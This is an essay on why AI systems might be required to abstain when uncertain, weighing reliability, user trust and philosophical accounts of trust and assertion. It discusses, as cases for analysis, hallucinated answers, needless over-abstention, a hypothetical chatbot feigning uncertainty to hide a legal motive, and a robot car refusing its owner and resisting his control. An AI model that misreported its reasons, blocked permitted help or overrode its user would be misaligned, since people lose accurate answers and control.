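# Reliability and User Trust as Reasons for Requiring AI Systems to Abstain When Uncertain

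## What abstention is and why it might be required

An AI system abstains when it declines to give a definite answer because it is too uncertain or lacks information on which the answer depends. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of this ability in language models, gives the example of a dog owner who asks a chatbot how much prednisone, a steroid, to give her dog. Her vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, but she does not mention the dog's weight. The prescribed dose would be 20 mg for a 4 kg dog and 150 mg for a 30 kg dog, so her question as asked has no single answer.

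The chatbot could answer "Give her 50 mg". That is right for a dog of exactly 10 kg, but the owner can't tell from the reply that the chatbot assumed a weight. It could hedge, with "probably around 50 mg, though it depends on her size". It could ask what the dog weighs. Or it could decline, with "I can't tell from this". Asking is best, since the owner can weigh the dog in a minute, and a bare "I don't know" would leave out the useful rule that the dose in milligrams is five times the dog's weight in kilograms. Kirichenko and colleagues count hedging, asking and declining all as abstention. Their definition covers any response that doesn't answer the question directly, including one that answers only part of it.

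In practice, the line between a hedged answer and an abstention is blurry. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a language model to classify replies as abstentions or answers. Its instructions list "making assumptions" as a sign of abstention, but exclude answers given "without sufficiently expressing caveats or uncertainty". Under these instructions, "assuming she weighs 10 kg, give 50 mg" could count as an abstention while "50 mg" alone would not, though a pet owner in a hurry might read both as the same dose. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, instead uses a scale from 0 for a full answer to 1 for full abstention, with a reply that declines and then offers a guess falling somewhere between. Any measure of how often a model abstains therefore depends partly on how the researchers define abstention.

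### Missing information, missing knowledge and safety refusals

Nobody can work out the dog's dose without her weight, but other questions have answers that the model lacks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A plausible but false answer like these, presented as if it were known, is called a hallucination.

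A clarifying question can get the model the information it needs to calculate the dog's dose, but it wouldn't help with the birthday, where the useful replies are "I don't know" or a suggestion of where the user could look. The two cases also differ in how easily a developer can detect them. A common method is to have the model estimate its confidence in an answer and abstain when the estimate is low, but Wen and colleagues note that whether a question is answerable at all is hard to express as confidence in an answer. For example, a model might be confident in its dose calculation even though it made up the dog's weight.

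Many researchers also use "abstention" for a third kind of declining, the refusal of unsafe requests. Wen and colleagues include requests that conflict with human values, and *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) had already grouped incorrect, unknown and unsafe answers together as occasions to abstain. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates all three kinds with matched pairs of questions. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" removes the ambiguity. A question about who wrote an invented novel has no answer, although the same question about *Pride and Prejudice* does. A request for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door is clear, and a model may well have the knowledge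 to fulfil it, so a model that declines does so because someone has judged the request harmful or against policy.

That last act is a safety refusal, which differs from abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues make the same distinction. They study questions that nobody can answer definitively and leave refusals based on policy, safety or copyright to other research. Supplying the missing information shows whether a system is abstaining or refusing. If the owner adds that her dog weighs 12 kg, a system that was abstaining can now answer 60 mg, whereas a system with a rule against giving doses will still decline. The arguments for the two practices also differ, because a safety refusal may withhold an accurate answer and so does not in itself make the remaining answers more accurate.

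Real policies mix topic and uncertainty as reasons to limit an answer. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a default based on topic. On medical, legal and financial matters, the model gives information without the definitive advice that a licensed professional would give (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The flat diagnosis "You have orthostatic hypotension" would go against this default, and it would also claim more than one symptom can support. The acceptable reply names that condition as the typical explanation, lists common causes and explains when to see a doctor.

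The distinction between these kinds of question may be less clear inside a model than in their definitions. For each kind, Itai and colleagues measured the average difference in internal activity between the two halves of their pairs in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They then added or subtracted that difference as the model generated replies. Using the difference from one kind of question also changed how often the model declined the other kinds. The three differences share a component, at least in a model of that size, which is a reason to check whether a change meant to increase abstention has also increased safety refusals.

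### Coverage, error and the cost of silence

Researchers need more than one number to describe how well a system abstains, because a system that never answers is never wrong. They use coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of work by Kalai and colleagues, reports how often two models abstained, were right and were wrong on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, was right on 22% and wrong on 26%, which gives a coverage of 48% and a selective risk of 26 out of 48, or about 54%. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, was right on 24% and wrong on 75%, which gives a coverage of 99% and a selective risk of about 76%.

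The newer model made about a third as many errors as the older one and gave two fewer correct answers per hundred questions, which is a large gain. However, more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, though the questions were hard. Because these are two different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of abstaining.

Over-abstention means declining questions that the system would have answered correctly. Some of the 52% may have been of this kind, but we cannot tell from the figures. Itai and colleagues use a slightly broader measure, the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains, which also penalizes a model for abstaining when its answer would have been wrong.

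Whether a system abstains too much or too little depends on its confidence threshold, the minimum probability of being right at which it answers. The threshold should be higher when an error would do more harm. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes training a model with one point for a correct answer, none for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer, and suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. With a penalty of 1, answering has a better expected score than abstaining once the chance of being right passes 50%. With a penalty of 100, the chance has to pass about 99%. A threshold works only if the system is calibrated, meaning that the confidence it states or holds internally matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system is 80% confident in its answers, about 80% of them are correct.

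### The argument in five steps

The case for a requirement to abstain runs as follows.

1. People in high-stakes settings act on answers that they cannot check for themselves.
2. Acting on such answers is justified only if they are reliable enough.
3. No system answers every question reliably, and a system that abstains on the questions about which it is uncertain makes its remaining answers more reliable.
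4. Users notice when a system abstains, and they adjust their reliance on it to match.
5. So there should be a requirement that AI systems abstain when they are too uncertain.

Few authors state the argument this explicitly. Kirichenko and colleagues start from the claim that "Reliability is key to user trust", and Kalai and colleagues (2025) write that hallucinations "undermine trust". Both groups then study models, and assume the effect on users rather than testing it.

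Step 1 is a claim about how people use these systems, so the evidence for it has to come from records of use, surveys and case reports. The claim holds much more strongly for some users than for others. A programmer can run a model's code to see whether it works, but a patient given a plausible account of a drug interaction usually has no such test. Even in medicine, where the worry is most common, much of the literature is commentary. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review (a survey of what research exists on a question), included 21 sources, and only five directly examined hallucinations, the reliability of outputs or ways to improve it.

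Deciding how reliable is reliable enough, in step 2, is a value judgement that no experiment can settle. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their work published in *Nature*, point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. The answer also depends on what the person would do otherwise. Someone with a vet on the telephone can do without a chatbot that is right nine times in ten, but perhaps not if no vet is within reach. Data on harms can inform the judgement, though Kalai and colleagues conceded in 2025 that it is impractical to set a general penalty reflecting real-world harm, because that harm varies with the problem, the application and the users.

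One of the two claims in step 3, that no system answers everything reliably, is hard to dispute. Some questions, like the one about the dog's dose, have no determinable answer, and others concern facts that barely appear in a model's training text. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical setting that if 20% of birthdays occur exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training and tools such as web search can reduce these errors, but neither can find a birthday that nobody has published.

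The other claim, that abstaining improves the remaining answers, holds only if the system abstains on the right questions. A system that skipped half its questions at random would, on average, have the same selective risk as before and half the coverage. So the evidence has to show that a system abstains on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. That evidence comes partly from mathematics and partly from testing models, and the tests give reason for caution. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models from 2024 and early 2025 frequently failed to abstain, and *Twin Worlds* (2026), which proposes a newer method of abstaining, still describes reliable abstention as a challenge.

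Step 4 is a psychological claim that users will notice the abstentions, infer that the other answers are better founded, and then rely on the system more where it is right and less where it is wrong. Any of these could fail. A user might take "I don't know" as a sign of a poor product and switch to one that always has an answer. Only experiments with people can test this step, because even a perfect score on AbstentionBench wouldn't show how users respond to abstentions.

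Step 5 does not follow from the first four steps alone. Requiring abstention makes sense only if the errors it prevents outweigh the good answers it suppresses, and only if no less burdensome remedy works as well, such as displaying a confidence level beside every answer or having a person review the doubtful ones.

### The reliability reason and the trust reason

Steps 2 and 3 together make up the reliability reason: abstention makes the answers that a system gives more deserving of trust. Step 4 is the trust reason: abstention leads users to trust and rely on the system to the right degree. The difference turns on a distinction between what a system deserves and what it gets. Warranted trust is trust that a system's actual reliability justifies, whereas reliance is what people do, acting on an output whatever they feel about its source. Reliance is appropriate when people follow the system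 where it is right and not where it is wrong. (Philosophers disagree about whether trust in a machine is possible at all, or only reliance.)

Reliability can be a reason to require abstention even when abstaining does not increase users' trust. Suppose a hospital laboratory uses a system that sorts scans and sends the low-confidence ones to a radiologist. The results that skip review are then more reliable, even if no patient or doctor ever learns that the system abstains. Or users might see the abstentions, dislike them, and not trust a system that deserves their trust. People choosing between models can also overlook reliability. Anyone who ranked the two OpenAI models by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, at 24% to 22%, despite its 75% error rate.

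The trust reason can also apply without the reliability reason, though this is less obvious. Suppose users believe nearly everything a chatbot outputs. An occasional "I'm not sure" might remind them that it is fallible and reduce their reliance to a sensible level, even if the chatbot expressed doubt more or less at random and its selective risk did not change.

Abstention could also lead users to trust a system more than they should. A user who sees a system decline half of her questions may reasonably assume that it has screened out the doubtful ones and that its remaining answers are sound. But on SimpleQA, more than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave were wrong. Abstention improved the answers here but perhaps also produced unwarranted trust, which a study would miss if it measured only the error rate or only how much users liked the system.

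Statements of principle often leave unclear which reason they rely on. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, states that "people need to be able to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us", and lists being calibrated among the norms of honesty. Being able to trust what an AI says might require only that it be trustworthy, or might also require that people can tell that it is.

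### Who would have to do what

If abstention is required, someone must be responsible for meeting the requirement. A model cannot pay a fine or appear before a court, so a duty on the model is a standard for its outputs. OpenAI's Model Spec contains such a standard, which OpenAI summarised in 2025 as saying that indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised the Spec on 18 August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Under this standard, the chatbot in the dog example should ask for her weight.

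A duty on the developer concerns the training and testing that produce that behaviour. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers currently have an incentive to neglect it, because most well-known benchmarks give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses will score higher than an otherwise identical one that sometimes abstains. A developer also cannot know the stakes of every use in advance, since the same model may help a child with homework in one product and answer questions about animal medicines in another.

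The organisation that deploys the model is in a better position to judge. Wen and colleagues leave the rule for combining the different grounds for abstaining to each system's designer, because they think it should vary with the application. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer places ahead of every conversation, could make models abstain more often without retraining. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for errors in each test question, to see whether a model adjusts its abstentions to it. If developers can train models to do this well, deployers can set the threshold for abstaining. A veterinary pharmacy could also make the dog's weight a required field, or send unanswered questions to a pharmacist.

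Reliability and user trust create different responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. A developer can measure selective risk before release, so the reliability reason leads fairly directly to a duty that can be audited. How users respond depends on who they are, what the screen shows them and what happens after the system declines, and the deployer controls most of that. Users may also bear some of the burden. The Model Spec of October 2025 stated that users should not rely solely on the model's response for medical, legal and financial matters, and OpenAI pointed to ChatGPT's general notice about checking important facts. That advice is sound for people who can consult an expert, but the argument for requiring abstention starts from those who have no practical way to follow it.

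## Philosophical arguments about trusting a system that declines to answer

Suppose a man with epilepsy wakes at two in the morning and can't remember whether he took his evening tablet. Missing a dose could bring on a seizure, and doubling it could make him ill. He lives alone and can't reach a doctor until eight. He asks a chatbot whether he should take a tablet now.

A man who can't remember whether he has taken his tablet might ask a chatbot if he should take one. "Yes, take one" would be a guess, because nothing he has typed shows whether he has already had it. "I don't know, please ask a doctor" would be true but would leave him no closer to knowing what to do. A longer reply could explain that the chatbot can't tell whether he took the tablet, suggest that he count those left in the packet, repeat the leaflet's advice about late doses, and list the symptoms that call for an ambulance.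 Both the short "I don't know" and the longer reply count as abstention, since neither answers his question directly.

Philosophers have long argued about what makes someone trustworthy and when a speaker has the right to make a claim. They wrote mainly about people, so for each account we have to ask which of these replies it supports and whether it applies to a machine at all.

### Trust as reliance on goodwill

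In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier complained that moral philosophers had hardly written about trust, and distinguished it from reliance. She argued that trusting people means depending on their goodwill towards us, while merely relying on them means depending on their habits, fears or self-interest. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he did not keep his routine for their sake. Reliance can also outlast trust. After someone has poisoned food in the only local shop, customers may keep buying there, counting on the new security guards to deter the poisoner.

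Baier analyzes trust as a three-part relation in which one person trusts another with something valued. The trusted person has some discretion over how to look after it, within limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has overstepped those limits, even if his motives were kind.

One of her examples is very close to abstention. When we ask a stranger for directions in a foreign city, we trust the stranger to direct us properly or to tell us if they do not know the way. The stranger can therefore meet our trust by honestly saying "I don't know", but lets us down by inventing a route. The example counts against telling the man with epilepsy "Yes, take one" and in favour of both other replies.

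Baier also gives a reason to prefer the longer reply. She observes that the most important things we entrust to others need more than noninterference to thrive. A bare "I don't know" does not harm the man, but he asked for help looking after his health. How much help he could expect depends on what he has entrusted and to whom. We expect less from a passer-by than from a nurse, for example.

Discretion also creates a risk of concealment. A plumber or surgeon who has been careless can pretend that the result came from honest judgement, so trusting them includes trusting them not to mislead us about how they used their discretion. A company that runs a chatbot has discretion over when the chatbot answers. Suppose the company makes it claim uncertainty whenever a question might lead to a lawsuit. A user who reads "I'm not certain" cannot tell that the reply was written to avoid legal risk.

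This fails a test that Baier proposed, by which a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either side relies on qualities in the other that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance. The company in this example relies on its users' ignorance of the real reason for the abstentions. If they learned it, they would stop taking the abstentions as signs of doubt. Baier worried that her test barely applied to brief encounters, such as those between strangers in a library. Asking a chatbot one question is a brief encounter, but the test better fits a company's dealings with its users, which may go on for years.

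Baier's account of trust is hard to apply to machines. Nobody has shown that a chatbot bears its users any goodwill, and without goodwill a user can rely on it but not trust it, just as Kant's neighbours relied on his routine. However, Baier allowed that people can trust firms and nations as well as individuals. A user might therefore trust the company behind the chatbot, and then it matters whether the company considered the user's interests when it decided how certain the chatbot must be before it answers.

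### Declining as a way of keeping one's word

Katherine Hawley thought that commitment, rather than goodwill, distinguishes trust from reliance, whatever the motive behind the commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates her view with a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities. You might come to rely on his leftovers, but you are not trusting him, because he never committed to feeding you. If he had promised to share his lunch and then ate it all, you could fairly complain. Lewendon-Evans, in a review of Hawley's *How To Be Trustworthy*, notes that on her account a commitment need not be explicit, since conventions and expectations can also create one.

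*How to be trustworthy* (Hawley, 2019) defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. A person can do this by fulfilling the commitments she makes and by taking care over which ones she makes. Hawley extends this idea to speech by treating an assertion as a promise to speak truthfully, which the speaker keeps or breaks as she speaks. Keeping that promise requires both sincerity and competence on the matter. In an earlier essay in *Featured Philosop-her*, Hawley (2015) describes people who are "terribly nice" yet untrustworthy because they overestimate how much they know.

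On this account, a system can be trustworthy in declining to answer. If the chatbot had told the man "Yes, take one," it would have promised that the answer was true, and only luck could have made it so. By saying "I don't know," it promised only that it lacked the answer, and it kept that promise. A system that has the answer but says "I don't know" breaks the promise, and its reply is as false as a wrong dose would be, though it may do less damage.

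Hawley also described a "clean-hands" vice, the opposite of overcommitment, in which people hedge everything, say only that they will try to meet a deadline, and never volunteer information for fear of getting something wrong. Such people rarely break promises because they make so few. In the 2019 book, she accepts that trustworthiness, considered narrowly, tends to discourage us from making new commitments, which does significant harm to us and the people around us, and that it can lead us to act ungenerously.

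A company that aimed only at trustworthiness in Hawley's sense would have a reason to build a system that abstains too often, and that system would deserve trust in everything it did answer. So trustworthiness can't be all we want from a system. By Hawley's definition, the short "I don't know" and the longer reply to the man with epilepsy are equally trustworthy, so the longer reply must be better for some other reason, such as generosity or a prior undertaking to help.

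A chatbot arguably can't make a promise in the sense Hawley needs, because there is no agreement that it can understand what it is to owe someone the truth. A company can make promises, in its advertising, its terms of service or a published standard such as OpenAI's Model Spec, though Hawley was sceptical about extending the difference between trust and reliance to groups, so this step is open to dispute. Placing the commitment with the company has the practical advantage that it can vary between products. A company that invites patients to ask its app about their medicines at any hour has committed to more than one whose writing assistant can also answer some pharmacology questions.

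### Well-placed trust instead of more trust

Baier and Hawley describe what people deserve when others trust them, while Onora O'Neill asks what a society that worries about trust should aim at. In *How to trust intelligently* (2013), O'Neill called the popular goal of having more trust "a stupid aim". In her view, sensible people want to trust where trust is deserved and to mistrust where it isn't. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she said that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim", and gave the example of investors who had too much trust and handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff.

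If people trust a chatbot less after it begins to decline questions, its developer can't yet tell, by O'Neill's standard, whether abstaining has failed. The fall in trust is an improvement if users had been believing wrong answers about medicines and have now stopped, but part of it is a loss if they have also stopped believing the right answers.

O'Neill wrote that trust is well placed when it concerns matters in which the other party is reliable, competent and honest, so her criteria apply separately to each subject. A chatbot may be competent to report what a medicine's leaflet advises about late doses but unable to tell whether a particular man took his tablet. Its abstentions help him decide when to trust it only if it abstains on the questions it isn't competent to answer. The longer reply does this in a single message by answering the part about the leaflet and declining the part about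 what he did. A disclaimer under every reply, right or wrong, doesn't help him tell which replies to trust.

In a lecture text that the University of Cambridge has published online, the speaker, apparently O'Neill, argues that we don't need trust where we have guarantees or proofs, and that some of the trust we place without them will inevitably be misplaced. Similarly, a system that abstains when uncertain will still give some wrong answers unless it answers only what it can prove, so users will need some way to judge how far to depend on its answers.

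Two of O'Neill's three criteria, reliability and competence, apply to machines fairly easily, but the third, honesty, is harder to apply. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high is inaccurate, but nobody would call it dishonest. A chatbot that gives a false reason for declining to answer looks more like a dishonest speaker, though it may be safer to say that the people who trained it to give that reason were dishonest.

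### Good informants

Edward Craig made a similar point in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), which asks why people would need a concept of knowledge at all. He answered that they need it to pick out good informants. A good informant must be likely enough to be right for the inquirer's purpose, and the inquirer must be able to recognise that person. If one villager in ten knows where the well is but nobody can tell which one, a visitor looking for water has no good informant.

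A chatbot that answers everything in the same assured tone puts its users in the visitor's position. It may be right seven times in ten, but they can't tell which answers are right. Abstention could help them tell, because if the system declines the questions it would get wrong, the fact that it answered is evidence that the answer is good. Of the accounts here, Craig's connects the reliability and trust reasons most closely, because on his account a good informant has to be both right and recognisable as right. It also gives a reason not to abstain too much, since someone who never answers is not an informant.

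Craig distinguished informants, who tell people things, from mere sources of information, such as a tree whose rings show its age. An informant can understand why someone is asking and offer what would help, even if the question is badly worded. The longer reply to the man who asked whether to take a tablet seems like an informant's, because it led him to the packet, where he may find what he needed to know.

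It is debatable whether a chatbot is an informant or only a very elaborate source of information. It answers questions in sentences, as informants do, but it is much less clear that it shares any purpose with the person asking. If it is only a source, its "I don't know" is like the blank display of a thermometer outside its range. This is still useful, because a blank display is much better than one that keeps showing the last reading.

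### The right to assert

Whereas Craig considers an inquirer choosing whom to ask, Timothy Williamson defended a rule for speakers in a 1996 article and a later book. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* states the rule as "One must: assert that p only if one knows that p." On this view, knowledge gives a speaker the authority to make an assertion, so asserting without knowing is like giving an order without the rank to give it.

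One of the main arguments comes from lotteries. In *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (1996), Keith DeRose imagined that you hold one of 20 million tickets, only one of which wins. Your ticket has a 99.999995% chance of losing. Yet before the draw, you don't seem to be in a position to say flatly, "It's a loser," though you may say that it is probably, or almost certainly, a loser. DeRose's explanation was that you don't know it will lose, however high the probability.

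If this is right, no confidence threshold short of certainty is enough by itself to justify a flat answer. Even the 99% threshold set by a heavy penalty for medical errors would be well below the confidence in the lottery case. In practice the rule is less demanding than this suggests, because it governs only flat assertions. A system that is 95% confident can still reply "probably". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker who retreats from a flat claim to a weaker one has replaced her first claim with one that she may have the authority to make.

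Many philosophers reject the rule. Jennifer Lackey, for instance, defends a weaker one, which requires only that the claim be reasonable to believe. This would let a system state without hedging what the evidence strongly supports. It also seems closer to what patients accept from doctors, who rarely wait until they know something in the strict sense before saying it.

Telling the man with epilepsy "Yes, take one" would break both Williamson's rule and Lackey's. "I don't know" is also an assertion, so it needs support, which it has here. Neither rule requires anyone to speak, so a system that never answered any question would obey both.

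The rule that one should assert only what one knows is hard to apply to a machine. Many philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it, and it is unsettled whether language models have beliefs. If they have none, the rule, taken literally, would bar them from asserting anything, even that Paris is in France, so it couldn't distinguish the questions a model should answer from those it should decline. A weaker version avoids some of this problem. According to *Assertion and Its Many Norms* (2017), Peter Unger, Michael Slote and DeRose held that to assert something is to represent oneself as knowing it. A reader who sees an unqualified statement about a dose will take it as something known, whatever is happening inside the model. The developer can foresee that, which is reason enough to have the model label its guesses.

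### Whether anyone can trust a machine

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that the whole discussion of trust in AI rests on a mistake, because people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. The paper responds to a European Commission expert group, which had proposed that AI technology itself should be trustworthy, as well as the people behind it.

Ryan sorts theories of trust into three families. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do what you need. The affective account adds that they act out of goodwill, and the normative account adds that they are answerable for what they ought to do. All three require confidence in the other party, a belief in its competence, and vulnerability to what it does, and Ryan grants that AI can meet these requirements. But AI feels nothing towards the people who use it, so it fails the affective account, and nobody can hold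 it responsible, so it fails the normative one. Only the rational account remains, and Ryan thinks it describes reliance rather than trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well for fear of legal sanctions, and who is not trustworthy even though they may find him reliable.

He also discusses a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani about a machine that refuses at night's worst moment, or something close to it. Tavani imagines that he owns a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur, Johnny-Bot. His wife needs to get to hospital in a hurry, and he tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani felt let down, but conceded that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betraying him, since its software left it no choice. Ryan agrees, and concludes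 that Tavani had misplaced his trust. (Johnny-Bot's refusal is closer to a safety refusal than to an abstention, as nothing in the story turns on uncertainty.)

Ryan's argument about words comes from a worry about responsibility. He warns that calling the machine trustworthy excuses the companies that build and deploy it from responsibility. He wrote about narrow AI, which is built for specific tasks, and today's chatbots are much more general. But his argument depends on whether a system can feel and be held responsible, so a wider range of skills would not refute it.

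In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) draw on Hawley's work to treat all trust in AI as trust in a contract, meaning any stated or implied behaviour that a user expects from a system. The system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. A person trusts the system if she believes that it can keep the contract and accepts the risk that it won't. Without risk to her there is no trust, so they dismiss experiments that only ask people whether they trust a model on some trivial task.

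Jacovi and colleagues define trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing how well the system keeps the contract would change how much people trust it. If a polished screen design wins users over, their trust is unwarranted, because they would trust the system just as much if the model behind the design got much worse. This is true even if the model happens to be excellent, although in that case nothing will expose the mistake. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

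Jacovi and colleagues also give an example in which a model sorts loan applicants into two classes and is right half the time, no better than chance. It is right for 90% of one group of applicants and for 10% of another group of the same size. A loan officer who knows this pattern can follow the model for the first group and ignore it for the second. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones. A version of the model that abstained on the second group would show the officer that pattern. It would answer 50% of cases (its coverage) and be wrong in 10% of those (its selective risk), although its underlying predictions would be the same as before.

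A contract for abstention might commit a system to answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right, and to explain why when it declines. But this approach doesn't settle which contracts a company should offer. A system that declined every medical question would be perfectly trustworthy under a contract never to give medical advice, but useless to the man with epilepsy. Users may also be wrong to believe that a system will keep its contract. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that contractual trust is not automatically appropriate, because a person's beliefs about a system may have little to do with how trustworthy it is.

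Ryan could reply to the contract view that believing a contract will be kept is just prediction, and therefore reliance rather than trust. Jacovi and colleagues partly concede this. They restrict their account to machines to which the user attributes intent, and accept that trust in other automation may count as reliance. For Ryan, attributing intent to the machine is the first problem. He seems to have the stronger argument about the moral meaning of "trust", since it is hard to see how a chatbot could betray anyone.

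But the case for abstention loses little if Ryan is right. Reliance, like trust, can be warranted or unwarranted in the causal sense, so the trust reason can be restated as a claim about reliance alone. The two sides also agree about who is responsible for failures. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer, and Ryan wants responsibility to stay with companies and the people in them.

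### When someone was owed help

The accounts so far mostly favour abstention over guessing, but the man in bed still has to take a tablet or not take one when the chatbot says "I don't know". Abstaining keeps an error out of the system's record but doesn't reduce his risk. If the chatbot had fairly good evidence that, for his medicine, a late tablet is safer than a missed one, withholding that evidence left him worse off than he needed to be. The value of a weak answer depends on how good his own guess would be, and at two in the morning that may not be very good.

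This objection is strongest when the person was owed help, and Hawley's writing offers support for both sides of the question of whether he was. In her 2015 essay she imagines being cross with a colleague who failed to remind her about a meeting. The fault is her own, since the colleague had no obligation to remind her. Someone who expects medical care from a general-purpose chatbot may be making the same mistake. But if expectations can create commitments, a company that encourages people to bring it their health questions can hardly claim to have made none.

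Baier also suggests that proper trust gives the trusted party a chance to accept or reject it, and to warn the other person if the trust is unwelcome. A company that doesn't want patients to depend on its product overnight should tell them so while the surgery is still open, because a warning that first appears at two in the morning comes too late to be of use. A bare "I don't know" also falls short most clearly on Baier's account, because the man asked for care.

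The remaining accounts are less help to him. The short reply meets O'Neill's standard because it stops him from trusting the chatbot on a point where it has no competence, but that standard leaves open what he should do next. On Craig's account, a chatbot that replies only "I don't know" is not an informant on this question, so he should look for another, which he can't do. On the contract view, the short reply breaks the contract if the company's terms promise support through the night, but not if they promise nothing.

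Williamson's rule forbids the flat "Yes, take one", but it permits a hedged statement that the system has the authority to make, such as "the leaflet for this medicine advises taking a late dose unless the next one is nearly due", if that is what the leaflet advises. It also permits telling him how to find out whether he took the tablet. Concern for truth therefore gives a system a reason to withhold only unsupported claims.

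The objection is therefore strong against a bare abstention but much weaker against the longer reply. The University of St Andrews, where Hawley taught, summarised her view in a 2019 notice of *How to be Trustworthy*: taking on too many commitments makes us untrustworthy, but taking on too few can make us bad friends, colleagues, parents or citizens. A chatbot has none of these roles, but the company that offers it to patients could fail them in a similar way.

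The longer reply won't always be enough to justify abstaining, though. A frightened man may read "probably" as "yes". And for some questions there is little to add. If the packet is empty and the label has worn off, the system may have nothing to offer except the emergency number. Abstaining then does some harm, and we can justify it only if a guess would be likely to do more. Some of what he is owed may also lie outside the conversation. If a clinic closed its night telephone line because it had installed the chatbot, the clinic owes him someone to call, however the chatbot words its reply.

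### Conditions for a trustworthy refusal to answer

None of these accounts gives a complete standard for a system that declines, but together they suggest four conditions.

1. Real uncertainty causes the refusal.
2. The refusal discriminates between questions.
3. The system states the reason truthfully.
4. The refusal leaves the person able to proceed.

The causal definition of warranted trust that Jacovi and colleagues give supports the first condition most clearly. If users treat an abstention as a sign of doubt, doubt should have caused the abstention. Hawley and Williamson also support the condition, since both say speakers should hold back because they lack competence or knowledge. As with the dog's weight, supplying the missing fact should change the reply. Once the man reports that tonight's tablet is still in the packet, the system should be able to tell him more. Whether the abstentions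 of actual models reflect uncertainty is an empirical question, and some evidence suggests that they may not.

A system that is truly uncertain about everything, and so declines everything, would satisfy this condition but be no use for deciding when to believe it. The second condition rules out such a system. It comes from Craig and O'Neill's points that an inquirer needs to recognise where an informant is good, and that trust is well placed only when it varies with competence from one matter to the next. The loan example also supports this condition. A system that refused any question containing the word "tablet" would fail it, because it would treat the advice on the leaflet and the man's memory of his evening as the same question.

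Most of the support for requiring a system to be truthful about why it declines comes from Baier, who demands that those we trust not mislead us about how they have used their discretion. Hawley's view of assertion as a promise and O'Neill's criterion of honesty also support this requirement, and Williamson's rule covers "I don't know" as much as any other claim. A system may still decline for reasons other than uncertainty. If its operator forbids advice on doses, it can meet the requirement by telling the user so. If it says it doesn't know instead, the user may conclude that nobody knows the answer and stop looking.

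The fourth condition has support from the fewest arguments. It rests on Baier's point that valued things need more than noninterference, Hawley's criticism of people who keep their hands clean, and Craig's account of an informant who responds to what the inquirer needs. O'Neill's criteria don't include it, Williamson's rule neither requires nor rules it out, and on the contract view it binds only a company that has promised it. What it requires also depends on the person's circumstances. "Ask your pharmacist" is enough for someone who can telephone one, but the man with epilepsy needs something he can do before eight o'clock.

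## When abstaining makes answers more reliable: the mathematics

A system that answers some questions and declines others needs a threshold for when to answer. Craig and O'Neill give reasons for having one but do not say where it should be. That depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and once someone has put a number on that difference, simple algebra gives the threshold.

### Chow's rule

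Suppose a system gains 1 point for a right answer, loses c points for a wrong one and scores 0 for abstaining. If its chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − c(1 − p).

Abstaining scores 0 for certain, so the system should answer only if this expression is greater than 0. Rearranging gives p(1 + c) > c, and therefore

p > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the confidence threshold for answering is 75%. The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who published papers in 1957 and 1970 on character-recognition machines and when they should reject a character instead of guessing.

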